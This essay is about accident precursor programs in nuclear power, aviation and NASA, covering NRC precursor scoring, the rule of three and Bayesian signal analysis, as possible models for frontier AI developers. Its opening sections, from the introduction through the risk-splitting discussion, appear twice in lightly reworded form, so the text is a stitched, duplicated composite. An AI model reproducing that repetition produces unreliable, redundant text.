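# Accident precursor programs in nuclear power and aviation as models for AI developers

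## What accident precursors are and why rare disasters make them useful

An accident precursor is an event or condition in a sequence that could have ended in a serious accident. Industries whose worst accidents are rare collect and study precursors because they have too few accidents to learn from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor program since 1979 and estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. Airlines and aviation regulators collect and grade close calls. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose models, have no program as well established, and it is unclear how much of the method they could borrow.

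An early example occurred on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant east of Toledo, Ohio, that was half a year old and running at 9 percent power. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes what happened. A control system meant to respond to broken steam pipes produced a false signal and began to close a feedwater valve. One of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost its water supply. With less heat leaving, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. It opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operator shut the reactor down by hand, but within six minutes the remaining water had reached its boiling point for that pressure. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling loop, rose to its maximum, as if the system had too much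 water rather than too little. About 25 minutes later the operator realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak.

Nobody was hurt, and the core survived. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, according to an NRC fact sheet, and the staff took the high water level in the pressurizer to mean that water covered the core. So they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

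The regulator's file lists a report from Davis-Besse about its stuck valve dated 7 October 1977, so word had left the plant within two weeks. But nobody turned that report into a warning that reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the report of an American expert committee, therefore overstates the case when it blames the missed warning on Davis-Besse's managers for telling nobody outside the plant what they had learned.

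### The vocabulary

The false signal at Davis-Besse was an initiating event, an occurrence that starts a possible accident sequence. Loss of outside power is another common initiating event. A barrier is anything that can stop the sequence before it causes harm. Some barriers are hardware, such as the block valve or a backup pump. Others are people, such as an operator who notices that the gauge readings are inconsistent or an engineer who refuses to restart a plant.

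Davis-Besse's relief valve also had a control circuit that was already missing a relay before the false signal occurred. This was a degraded condition, a period in which a barrier is missing or weakened, whether or not it is needed during that time. A plant can run for months with a broken backup pump without any visible consequence, but its risk is higher throughout those months.

A near miss is a precursor event that chance or a remaining barrier kept from causing harm. Both played a part at Davis-Besse, where an operator worked out what was wrong and the reactor happened to be at low power. Every near miss is a precursor, but some precursors, such as a missing relay on an uneventful day, are not near misses. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the safety consultant Corcoran (2004) describes an accident as a precursor with the absent aggravating factors added and the protections that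 worked taken away. He reserves "near miss" for cases where that difference was small or flimsy. Running a red light at a busy junction without hitting anyone qualifies, since all that was missing was another car. Another example is a steam pipe that burst at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in the mid-1990s while the workers who would have been beside it were at lunch.

Some organisations define "precursor" more broadly than others. The National Academy of Engineering defines it broadly as any condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident, while the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally limits the term to events with at least a one-in-a-million probability of core damage. A count of precursors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

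An event tree is a branching diagram that starts from an initiating event and splits at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. *Event tree*, an entry in the NRC's glossary, describes every path as ending in either a safe recovery or core damage. The tree for Davis-Besse starts from the false signal and has six branch points: whether the reactor shuts down, whether backup feedwater is available, whether the relief valve opens, whether it closes again, whether there is water to replace what escapes, and whether the operator closes the block valve. In the real event, the relief valve failed to close again, but the operator closed the block valve. If analysts assign a probability to each branch, they can multiply the probabilities along a path to get the chance that events will follow it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines many such trees with data on equipment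 failures to estimate how often an accident will happen.

### What a clean record can prove

Counting accidents is a poor substitute for studying precursors because a count of zero establishes little about the risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. If an event has not happened in n cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. They credit this formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30.

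The derivation is short. Suppose a reactor has the same small chance p of a core-damage accident in every year of operation, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

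If 100 reactors run for ten years without a core-damage accident, they accumulate 1,000 accident-free reactor-years, and the upper limit on the accident rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent per reactor-year. At that rate, the fleet would have an accident roughly every three years, so a decade without one would be unlikely but plausible. To show from accident counts alone that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the fleet would need 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, which would take 300 years.

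Observing one accident still leaves the rate very uncertain. With one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 4.7 accidents per thousand reactor-years, a roughly ninetyfold range. Accident counts are also slow to reveal a change in risk. If the annual risk at each of 100 reactors doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the fleet's chance of getting through the next year without an accident would fall only from 90 to 82 percent, so the increase would usually go unnoticed.

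Even these figures depend on treating all reactor-years as alike. Plants age, owners change, and regulators require new equipment, so a long accident-free record reflects an average over conditions that may no longer hold.

### Splitting the risk in two

Precursors are more common than accidents. Corcoran offers a rule of thumb that each step down in severity, from accident to near miss to lesser lapses, multiplies the number of events by about ten, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Their value for estimating risk comes from splitting one unknown into two:

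accident rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor runs on to an accident

If there are several kinds of precursor, the analyst does this for each kind and adds the products, taking care not to count the same sequence twice.

The first NRC precursor study gives an idea of the sizes involved. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that it covered 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors in about 19,400 event reports, and put the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 per thousand reactor-years. American plants had run for somewhat over 400 reactor-years by then. That makes roughly 0.4 precursors per reactor-year, and dividing the one figure into the other implies that an average precursor had a chance of about 1 in 170 of ending in severe core damage. (This is back-of-envelope arithmetic, and the average hides an enormous spread. The scores for 1985 alone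 ran from below one in a billion to above one in a hundred.)

Only the first of the two factors can be counted directly. If precursors occur independently, a count of 169 has a statistical error of about 13, or 8 percent, whereas an estimate based on a single accident has a ninetyfold range of uncertainty.

The second factor can't be measured directly, because nobody can let 170 stuck valves run their course to see how many lead to a melted core. Analysts have to estimate it from an event tree, using evidence about the separate barriers. Some of that evidence is solid, because plants test their pumps and generators and record how often they fail to start. The evidence for the human branches is much weaker. Before Three Mile Island, Corcoran writes, few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could miss the symptoms of a stuck-open relief valve, or that they would reduce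 the water supply while the reactor was running short. An analyst who scored Davis-Besse in 1978 would probably have assigned a low probability to operator error, which would have made the score far too low.

If the second factor, the conditional probability, is ten times too small, the estimated accident rate will also be ten times too small. This seems to me the main weakness of the approach, and counting more precursors, however accurately, doesn't fix it.

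## What accident precursors are and why rare disasters make them useful

An accident precursor is an event or condition in a sequence that could have ended in a serious accident. Industries whose worst accidents are rare collect and study precursors because they have too few accidents to learn from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has run a precursor program since 1979 and estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. Airlines and aviation regulators collect and grade close calls. The companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have no program as well established, and it is unclear how much of the method they could borrow.

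An early example occurred on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant east of Toledo, Ohio, that was half a year old and running at 9 percent power. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes the sequence. A control system meant to respond to broken steam pipes produced a false signal and began to close a feedwater valve. One of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost its water supply. With less heat leaving the reactor, pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operator shut the reactor down by hand, but within six minutes the remaining water had reached its boiling point for that pressure. Meanwhile, the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling loop, rose to its maximum, as if the system had too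 much water rather than too little. About 25 minutes later the operator realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak.

Nobody was hurt and the core survived. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to an NRC fact sheet, the control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The staff took the high pressurizer level to mean that water covered the core, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

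The NRC file lists a report from Davis-Besse dated 7 October 1977, so word of the plant's stuck valve had left the plant within two weeks. But nobody turned that report into a warning that reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), the report of an American expert committee, attributes the missed warning to a failure to share, but it overstates that failure by saying that Davis-Besse's managers learned from the stuck valve and told nobody outside the plant.

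### The vocabulary

The false signal at Davis-Besse was an initiating event, meaning something that starts a possible accident sequence. Loss of outside power is another common one. A barrier is anything that can stop the sequence before it causes harm. Barriers can be hardware, such as the block valve or a backup pump, or people, such as an operator who notices that gauge readings conflict or an engineer who refuses to restart a plant.

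Davis-Besse's relief valve control circuit also lacked a relay before the false signal occurred. This was a degraded condition, a period in which a barrier is missing or weakened, whether or not it is needed during that time. A plant can run for months with a broken backup pump without incident, but its risk is higher throughout.

A near miss is a precursor event in which a remaining barrier or chance prevented harm. Both helped at Davis-Besse, where an operator worked out what was wrong and the reactor happened to be at low power. Not every precursor is a near miss; a missing relay on a day when nothing else goes wrong is only a precursor. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the safety consultant Corcoran (2004) describes an accident as a precursor plus the aggravating factors that were absent, minus the protections that worked. He uses "near miss" only when the difference between the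 event and an accident was small or flimsy. Running a red light at a busy junction without hitting anyone qualifies, because a collision would have required only another car. So does a steam pipe burst at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in the mid-1990s, which happened while the workers it could have injured were at lunch.

Organisations define "precursor" differently. The National Academy of Engineering defined it broadly as any condition, event or sequence leading up to an accident, while the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally uses the word only for events with at least a one-in-a-million probability of core damage. A count of precursors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

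An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends in either a safe recovery or core damage, according to the NRC glossary entry *Event tree*. The tree for Davis-Besse starts from the false signal and has six branch points: whether the reactor shuts down, whether backup feedwater is available, whether the relief valve opens, whether it closes again, whether there is water to replace what escapes, and whether the operator closes the block valve. In the real event, the relief valve failed to close again, but the operator closed the block valve. Analysts can assign a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along a path to get the chance that events follow it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines many such trees with data on equipment failures to estimate how often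 an accident will happen.

### What a clean record can prove

A count of zero accidents establishes little about how likely an accident is. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. If an event has not happened in n cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. They credit this formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30.

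The derivation is short. Suppose a reactor has the same small chance p of a core-damage accident in every year of operation, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

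If 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident, they accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, and the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent per reactor-year. At that rate, the fleet would have a core-damage accident about every three years, so a decade without one would be lucky but believable. Showing by counting alone that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would require 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take this fleet 300 years.

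Observing one accident does not make the estimated rate much more certain. With a single accident in 1,000 reactor-years, the 90 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05 to 4.7 per thousand reactor-years, so the upper bound is about ninety times the lower. Accident counts are also slow to reveal a change in risk. If the risk at each of 100 reactors doubled from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 500, the fleet's chance of getting through the next year without an accident would fall only from 90 to 82 percent, so the change would usually go unnoticed.

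Even these figures are based on the assumption that every reactor-year is alike. But plants age, owners change, and regulators demand new equipment, so a long accident-free record is an average over conditions that may no longer hold.

### Splitting the risk in two

Precursors are more common than accidents. Corcoran offers a rule of thumb that each step down in severity, from accident to near miss to lesser lapses, multiplies the number of events by about ten, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. Their value for estimating risk comes from splitting one unknown into two:

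accident rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor runs on to an accident

When there are several kinds of precursor, the analyst repeats this calculation for each kind and adds the products, taking care not to count the same sequence twice.

The first NRC precursor study gives an idea of the sizes involved. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that it covered 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors in about 19,400 event reports, and put the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 per thousand reactor-years. American plants had run for somewhat over 400 reactor-years by then. That makes roughly 0.4 precursors per reactor-year, and it implies that an average precursor had a chance of about 1 in 170 of ending in severe core damage. (This is back-of-envelope arithmetic, and the average hides an enormous spread. The scores for 1985 alone ran from below one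 in a billion to above one in a hundred.)

The precursor rate is the only quantity analysts can measure directly by counting. If precursors occur independently, a total of 169 has a statistical error of about 13, or 8 percent, which is far smaller than the ninetyfold range of uncertainty that a single accident leaves.

Analysts can't measure the conditional probability directly, because that would mean letting 170 stuck-valve incidents run their course to see how many melted a core. Instead, they estimate it from an event tree, using evidence about each barrier. Some of that evidence is solid, because plants test their safety equipment and record how often it fails. The evidence about operators is much weaker. Before Three Mile Island, Corcoran writes, few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could miss the symptoms of a stuck-open relief valve, or that they would reduce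 the water supply while the reactor was running short. An analyst who scored Davis-Besse in 1978 would probably have judged operator error unlikely, and the score would have been far too low.

If the conditional probability is ten times too small, the estimated accident rate will also be ten times too small, however carefully analysts count the precursors. Comparisons between years or plants are more reliable, because the trend or ranking can still be right if the model is wrong by about the same factor each year or at each plant.

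### The steps of a precursor program

Getting from an odd event to a usable number takes six steps.

1. Notice. Somebody has to see that today's oddity could be an ingredient of a disaster. Corcoran counts about half a dozen recorded cases of Concorde airliners meeting runway debris or bursting tyres before the fatal crash, and wonders how many more went unrecorded.
2. Report. The person who noticed has to tell the people who collect such events. American nuclear plants must do so by law, and with NRC inspectors permanently on site Sattison judges compliance to be "virtually absolute".
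3. Screen. Most reports lead nowhere. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the share that drops out at the first reading at about 85 percent.
4. Score. Analysts estimate how far the event went towards disaster, which for a reactor means a probability of core damage.
5. Add up. Single scores become rates, and analysts test whether the rates are rising or falling over the years.
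6. Act. Plants repair equipment, regulators change what they require, and analysts correct their risk models where an event took a path that the models had left out.

In 1977 the Davis-Besse crew noticed the open valve, though slowly, and the plant reported it. The plant also installed its missing relay and planned extra alarms. But no one scored the event's risk at the time. A review group urged the NRC in 1978 to put precursors through formal risk analysis as they occurred, yet the agency set up its program only in the summer of 1979, after Three Mile Island, so the event tree for Davis-Besse was made in hindsight.

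### An outcome to test culture against

Precursor scores also interest people who study safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation weighs safety against other goals. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the International Atomic Energy Agency developed the concept while analysing the Chernobyl disaster. Researchers have since tried to measure safety culture with surveys, interview ratings, or behavioural indicators such as how quickly managers answer a safety complaint.

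A measure of safety culture is supposed to show which organisations are safer, and testing it requires a record of how safe they turned out to be. Accidents are usually too rare to provide one. If a researcher surveys twenty plants and none has ever damaged a core, the researcher can't use the accident record to tell a good questionnaire from a useless one. Precursor scores vary between plants and from year to year, so researchers can test whether a culture measure predicts them. The comparison is imperfect, because a plant where people speak up may also report more of its precursors.

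Data on disasters are even scarcer for frontier AI. The field has had no catastrophes to check a culture survey against, and its clean record is short. Ten developers observed for four years without a catastrophe would provide 40 developer-years of data, and by the rule of three, the catastrophe rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent per developer per year. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, although developers replace their models every few months. Near misses could fill the gap if someone can estimate how likely each was to lead to disaster.

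## How the National Academy of Engineering described precursor management

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while re-entering the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and pierced the heat protection on the left wing. NASA had seen foam strikes for years, on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to regard the strikes as normal. By the rule of three, about 65 harmless strikes are still consistent with a loss rate as high as nearly 5 percent per strike.

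That same month the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, began a project on whether people can recognise such signals before an accident or only afterwards. Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and Howard Kunreuther of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee. In July it held a two-day workshop in Washington for people from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power. NASA and the NRC were among the funders. The resulting book, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, eds., 2004), combines the committee's findings with papers by experts who disagree on several points.

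### The committee's recommendations

Precursors improve risk models and reveal trends. They also keep people alert in organisations where nothing has gone badly wrong for years, which the National Academy of Engineering committee thought was perhaps their greatest benefit.

A precursor can be easier to investigate than an accident, because the equipment is usually intact and witnesses are more willing to talk. But liability law discourages written reports, because after an accident lawyers can often obtain a company's old precursor reports and use them to argue that it knew of the danger. Some companies therefore prefer to pass on news of precursors by word of mouth.

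Most of the committee's 11 recommendations concern how a company should set up a program. The company should first analyse its hazards to decide which events count as precursors, then describe those events in words that everyone expected to report them will understand. It should make honest reporting safe and rank the reports with the same hazard analysis. Managers at every level should back the program and publicise measurable improvements. The committee also wanted companies to share what they learn with each other and with other industries. It wanted regulators of hazardous industries to draft a precursor policy if they had none, and public agencies to fund research.

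The evidence for this advice was fairly thin. The committee cited safety improvements that followed precursor programs in aviation and elsewhere, but it knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit study and conceded that researchers had not evaluated the competing methods well enough. Even so, IRGC, a risk-governance organisation in Switzerland, still recommended the book as an introduction for newcomers in *Assessing and Managing Emerging Risks* (2018).

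### Broad and narrow definitions

The committee defined precursors broadly, to include equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes, but kept them separate from background conditions such as an organisation's culture. This separation matters when testing a culture measure against precursor counts. If poor culture itself counted as a precursor, the test would partly compare culture with itself.

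The contributors defined "precursor" differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) asked workshop participants to use a narrower definition, "events in the accident chain". Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, limits the word to events that have not yet resulted in an accident. Corcoran applies it to any situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one, so an accident can itself be a precursor. In January 2002, a woman died at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later, a second woman died in the same operating room in the same way. The first death was a precursor by Corcoran's definition but not by Carroll's.

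A narrow definition gives analysts a manageable number of comparable events, but people may not report a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the definition. In *Understanding Accident Precursors*, Tamuz (2004) calls this defining a danger away, and describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers did not report because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error.

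The committee accepted that either choice has drawbacks. It added that even a program with strict criteria may need a way to report unexpected severe events. It also warned that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology or a system without a quantitative risk analysis. Frontier AI is new and lacks such an analysis.

### Where to set the threshold

A low reporting threshold can produce more reports than analysts can read. When the committee met, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American program used mainly by pilots, was receiving about 2,900 reports a month and had the resources to log only 15 to 20 percent of them. Carroll writes that a typical nuclear plant formally identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90 percent of which it would have ignored a decade earlier.

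Suppose a plant has 2,000 unusual events a year and 20 of them are serious, meaning they could have grown into an accident. Its analysts have 200 working days and need one day per report. (All these figures except the 2,000 are invented.) With a high reporting threshold, staff report half of the serious events and 2 percent of the harmless ones. With a low threshold, they report 95 percent of the serious events and half of the harmless ones.

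| Program | Reports filed | Serious events reported | Serious events analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Low threshold, analysts pick reports at random | 1,009 | 19 | about 4 |
| Low threshold, with a quick first reading | 1,009 | 19 | about 17 |

The low threshold brings in almost twice as many real warnings as the higher one, but without a screen the analysts study fewer than half as many, because they only have time for 200 of the 1,009 reports. The last row assumes that readers spend ten minutes on each report, discard 85 percent of the harmless ones, and wrongly discard a tenth of the serious ones. The 85 percent is roughly the share of all reports that the NRC drops at this stage. This first reading takes 21 days and leaves about 166 reports, so the analysts finish within their 200 days.

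A low reporting threshold works well only if the reports can be screened with little effort and fair accuracy. That accuracy is doubtful, because a reader may well fail to recognise a serious report about a hazard that nobody has seen before.

### Paté-Cornell on signals

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford University risk analyst who sat on the committee, treats a precursor as an imperfect signal whose meaning depends on how often it is wrong. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) draws on her study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, which used data from the first 33 flights. Technicians had found a few poorly glued tiles, even though such tiles could pass the standard pull test. She and a student estimated that each flight had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the shuttle to tile failure, and that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of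 that risk.

NASA thought the estimate was too high and had a contractor redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell concludes that lost tiles were the wrong precursor to count because they were too rare to support a stable estimate.

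She recommends Bayesian reasoning for interpreting signals. The analyst starts with a base rate, the probability before the signal arrives, and updates it using the signal's rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose that 1 tile in 1,000 is badly bonded, and that an ultrasonic test flags 90 percent of bad tiles and 5 percent of sound ones. (These numbers are invented. Paté-Cornell complains that NASA never developed an effective test of this kind.) If the test flags a tile, the probability that it is bad is:

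P(bad | flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

A flagged tile has a 1.8 percent chance of being bad, about 18 times the 0.1 percent chance for a tile picked at random. More than 98 percent of flags are false alarms, but they are still worth acting on if rechecking a tile is easy and losing a shuttle would be disastrous.

A second flag would raise the probability to about 24 percent, but only if the two tests err independently. If the same quirk in a sound tile causes both tests to flag it, the second flag adds almost no information. The base rate matters just as much. If only 1 tile in 10,000 is bad, the probability after the first flag is 0.18 percent instead of 1.8, so a tenfold error in the base rate produces an almost tenfold error in the answer. For accidents that have never happened, the base rate has to come from a model or expert judgement.

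People's reactions also affect how sensitive an alarm should be. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) models how people respond to an alarm after earlier false alerts. For example, if a smoke alarm detects 95 percent of fires but residents heed it only half the time, they act in about 48 percent of fires. If a less sensitive alarm detects 70 percent of fires and residents heed it 90 percent of the time, they act in 63 percent. The less sensitive alarm also gives them less time to escape, so choosing between the two requires a value judgement about false alerts and missed fires.

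James Bagian, who ran the patient safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had to choose how many safety alerts to send to hospitals. His keynote address, *The Opportunity of Precursors* (Bagian, 2004), reports that his office could easily have issued 100 a day. It issued three or four a month so that hospitals would keep reading them, and its leaders accepted that they might have to answer for an injury they had not warned about.

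### What people report, and what happens next

This analysis depends on what people choose to report. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse ask whether reports are a representative sample of what happens. The committee listed reasons they might not be, including fear of blame, reluctance to report a colleague and lack of time. These pressures don't affect all events equally. Suppose a plant has 100 equipment faults and 300 human slips in a year, and staff report 60 percent of the faults but 10 percent of the slips. Managers will see reports of 60 faults and 30 slips and conclude that equipment is the bigger problem.

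Automatic monitoring avoids some of this bias. Tamuz notes that computers count known kinds of event more reliably than volunteers do, but volunteers are better at explaining why something happened and revealing hazards nobody had thought to monitor. Pilots' reports showed that drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a lethal distraction. Classification can hide patterns in either kind of data. When two aircraft came too close, the American aviation regulator recorded an "operational error" if it held the controller responsible and a "pilot deviation" if it held the pilot responsible. It kept the two categories in separate databases, which made common causes harder to find.

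Bagian's answer to fear of blame was a system that staff would consider fair, though not blame-free. The VA promised not to use a safety investigation to punish anyone, except for criminal acts, acts under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and purposely unsafe acts, which it handled separately. Reporting then rose thirtyfold, although Bagian says that he cannot prove the new rules caused the increase. (Whether more reports signal a better culture or more danger is a separate question.)

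He also argues that compulsory reporting doesn't work, because people report only what they want to. Sattison's description of nuclear compliance as "virtually absolute" seems to contradict this. Compliance probably depends on whether anyone else can see the event. A reactor shutdown is hard to hide from an on-site inspector, whereas a doctor may be the only person who knows about a slip that harmed nobody.

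Even a good investigation can fail when managers have to act on it. Carroll found that investigation teams at nuclear plants wanted to dig for causes, while their managers wanted quick fixes that restored control. Managers often stayed away until a draft report arrived, and some recommendations were then watered down or refused because of cost. A chemical company that Carroll describes handled a furnace fire differently. The team's explicit goal was to educate the managers, so it presented the facts and the chain of causes without recommendations. The managers had to understand the problem and commission solutions themselves.

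### Numbers or discussion

The sharpest disagreement in the book is about how to use reports. Bagian argues that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often something happens and are best used to find weaknesses. In his example, "sandbags" containing magnetic particles pinned a patient to an MRI scanner, which has a very strong magnet. The VA had no earlier report of this kind, so the problem would have ranked as negligible in its statistics. Bagian's staff instead visited hospitals, found that similar problems were common, and issued a national alert.

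Paté-Cornell calculated frequencies from voluntary reports. Among 1,000 anonymous reports by Australian anaesthetists, 80 concerned a disconnected breathing circuit. Her team assumed that anaesthetists reported 10 percent of disconnections and estimated 7.2 disconnections per 10,000 operations. If anaesthetists report only 5 percent, the true rate is twice as high. As with precursor scores, the ranking of hazards can still be right despite such errors if the errors are similar in size.

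Carroll's approach differs more from Paté-Cornell's than Bagian's does. He values investigations partly as conversations in which engineers, operators and managers discover that they have been working from different assumptions. Such conversations don't require probabilities, but NASA's technicians could not have determined from conversation alone which of the shuttle's thousands of tiles to inspect first. The Kennedy Space Center used Paté-Cornell's risk map for that.

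Neither side had strong evidence that its approach prevents accidents. Bagian reports that fewer than 1 percent of the VA's in-depth investigations ended without corrective action, compared with more than half under the old system, but this measures activity rather than injuries avoided. Paté-Cornell says an airline changed its maintenance after her group calculated the risk from wing flaps that sometimes dropped on one side, a fault that had never caused an accident. She also treats the loss of Columbia as proof of her tile study's value, which goes too far because the debris seems to have first struck a part of the wing edge that her study had generally not examined.

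The tile study also shows that a risk estimate achieves little unless managers keep using it. NASA raised the technicians' pay, which reduced turnover, but the Johnson Space Center managers who set the maintenance procedures decided that the study did not justify changing them. The day after Columbia was lost, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of the report because it could no longer find its own.

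## How the NRC scores a reactor event

In 1978 the Lewis Committee urged the NRC to analyse precursors. The agency had formed the committee to evaluate WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, which used event trees to estimate how likely American reactors were to have a serious accident. The committee wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to precursors and other experts to review the results.

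A special inquiry into the accident at Three Mile Island similarly concluded that the regulator and the power companies had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up the program in 1979 and first ran it from an office that analysed operating data. When its commissioners moved the program to the research office in 1998, they insisted that the work stay independent of licensing. Analysts have scored more than 900 precursors, the oldest from 1969, according to their handbook, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025).

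### From a loose wire to a published score

On 5 October 2024, staff at the South Texas Project Unit 1 reactor tested a relief valve on the pressurizer and found that it would not open from the control room. According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025), a fastener on one of the valve's wires had come loose. The valve could still open automatically, but operators had been unable to open it by hand since workers fitted a new part in November 2021. This degraded condition had gone unnoticed for almost three years.

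Operators need the valve if the steam generators stop removing heat. They can then pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through the relief valves, a procedure called feed and bleed.

The company that holds a plant's operating licence must send the NRC a licensee event report about certain kinds of event. South Texas sent its report on 23 December 2024, according to an NRC letter to the company. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, reads these reports for the NRC and passes on any that meet at least one of five criteria:

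- The reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong, such as control rods failing to insert.
- The reactor shut down because of an event that could start a core-damage sequence, such as a loss of outside power or a broken pipe.
- A safety system lost one or more of its trains, the duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the same job.
- The licensee's own calculation put the risk at one in a million or more.
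- The reader thinks, from experience, that the event could have led to core damage.

The South Texas valve met the third criterion, since pressurizer relief valves are on the list of safety equipment.

An NRC analyst then checks whether the event can be ruled out quickly. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that it falls below the threshold. Sometimes the analyst needs no calculation. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the example of the Hatch 2 reactor, where a false signal cut off an emergency cooling pump for about four hours. The plant's operating rules allowed 14 days for a repair, so the analyst dropped the case.

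The analyst can also use a score from the NRC's inspectors. When a licensee has made a mistake, the inspectors estimate how much it raised the risk and give the finding a colour, from green to red. The precursor program usually adopts that colour for a degraded condition, but it can't if the reactor shut down, other faults overlapped with this one, or nobody was to blame. At South Texas, other faults overlapped and the NRC had identified no failing by the company, so the valve needed its own analysis.

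Because the precursor program scores events without regard to fault, it can score events that the inspection process does not. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC made a preliminary finding against the licensee but could not show that poor maintenance had caused the failure, so the inspection process produced no final score. The precursor analysts still calculated a score for each of the plant's two reactors, 10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁶, and counted both as precursors.

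To score the South Texas valve fault, the analyst marked the valve as failed in a computer model of the plant and recalculated the risk. The NRC counts at most one year of a fault, so the score left out two of the three years. The analyst split the remaining year into 8,724 hours in which only this valve was faulty and 36 hours in which the plant's other relief valve was also out of service for tests and maintenance. The added risk was 5.6×10⁻⁷, a little over half the threshold.

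But the model left out fires inside the plant. The licensee had its own fire model, which put the frequency of core damage from fires at 6.3×10⁻⁷ a year and multiplied it by 1.78 if this valve was unavailable. The extra risk over a year was therefore:

(1.78 − 1) × 6.3×10⁻⁷ ≈ 4.9×10⁻⁷

Including fires, the total was just over 10⁻⁶. The analyst also searched for "windowed" events, the NRC's term for faults that overlap in time. Faults described in four other reports from the same reactor, involving chillers, cooling water and an injection pump, added 1.4×10⁻⁶, bringing the total to about 2.5×10⁻⁶. The NRC published this as 3×10⁻⁶.

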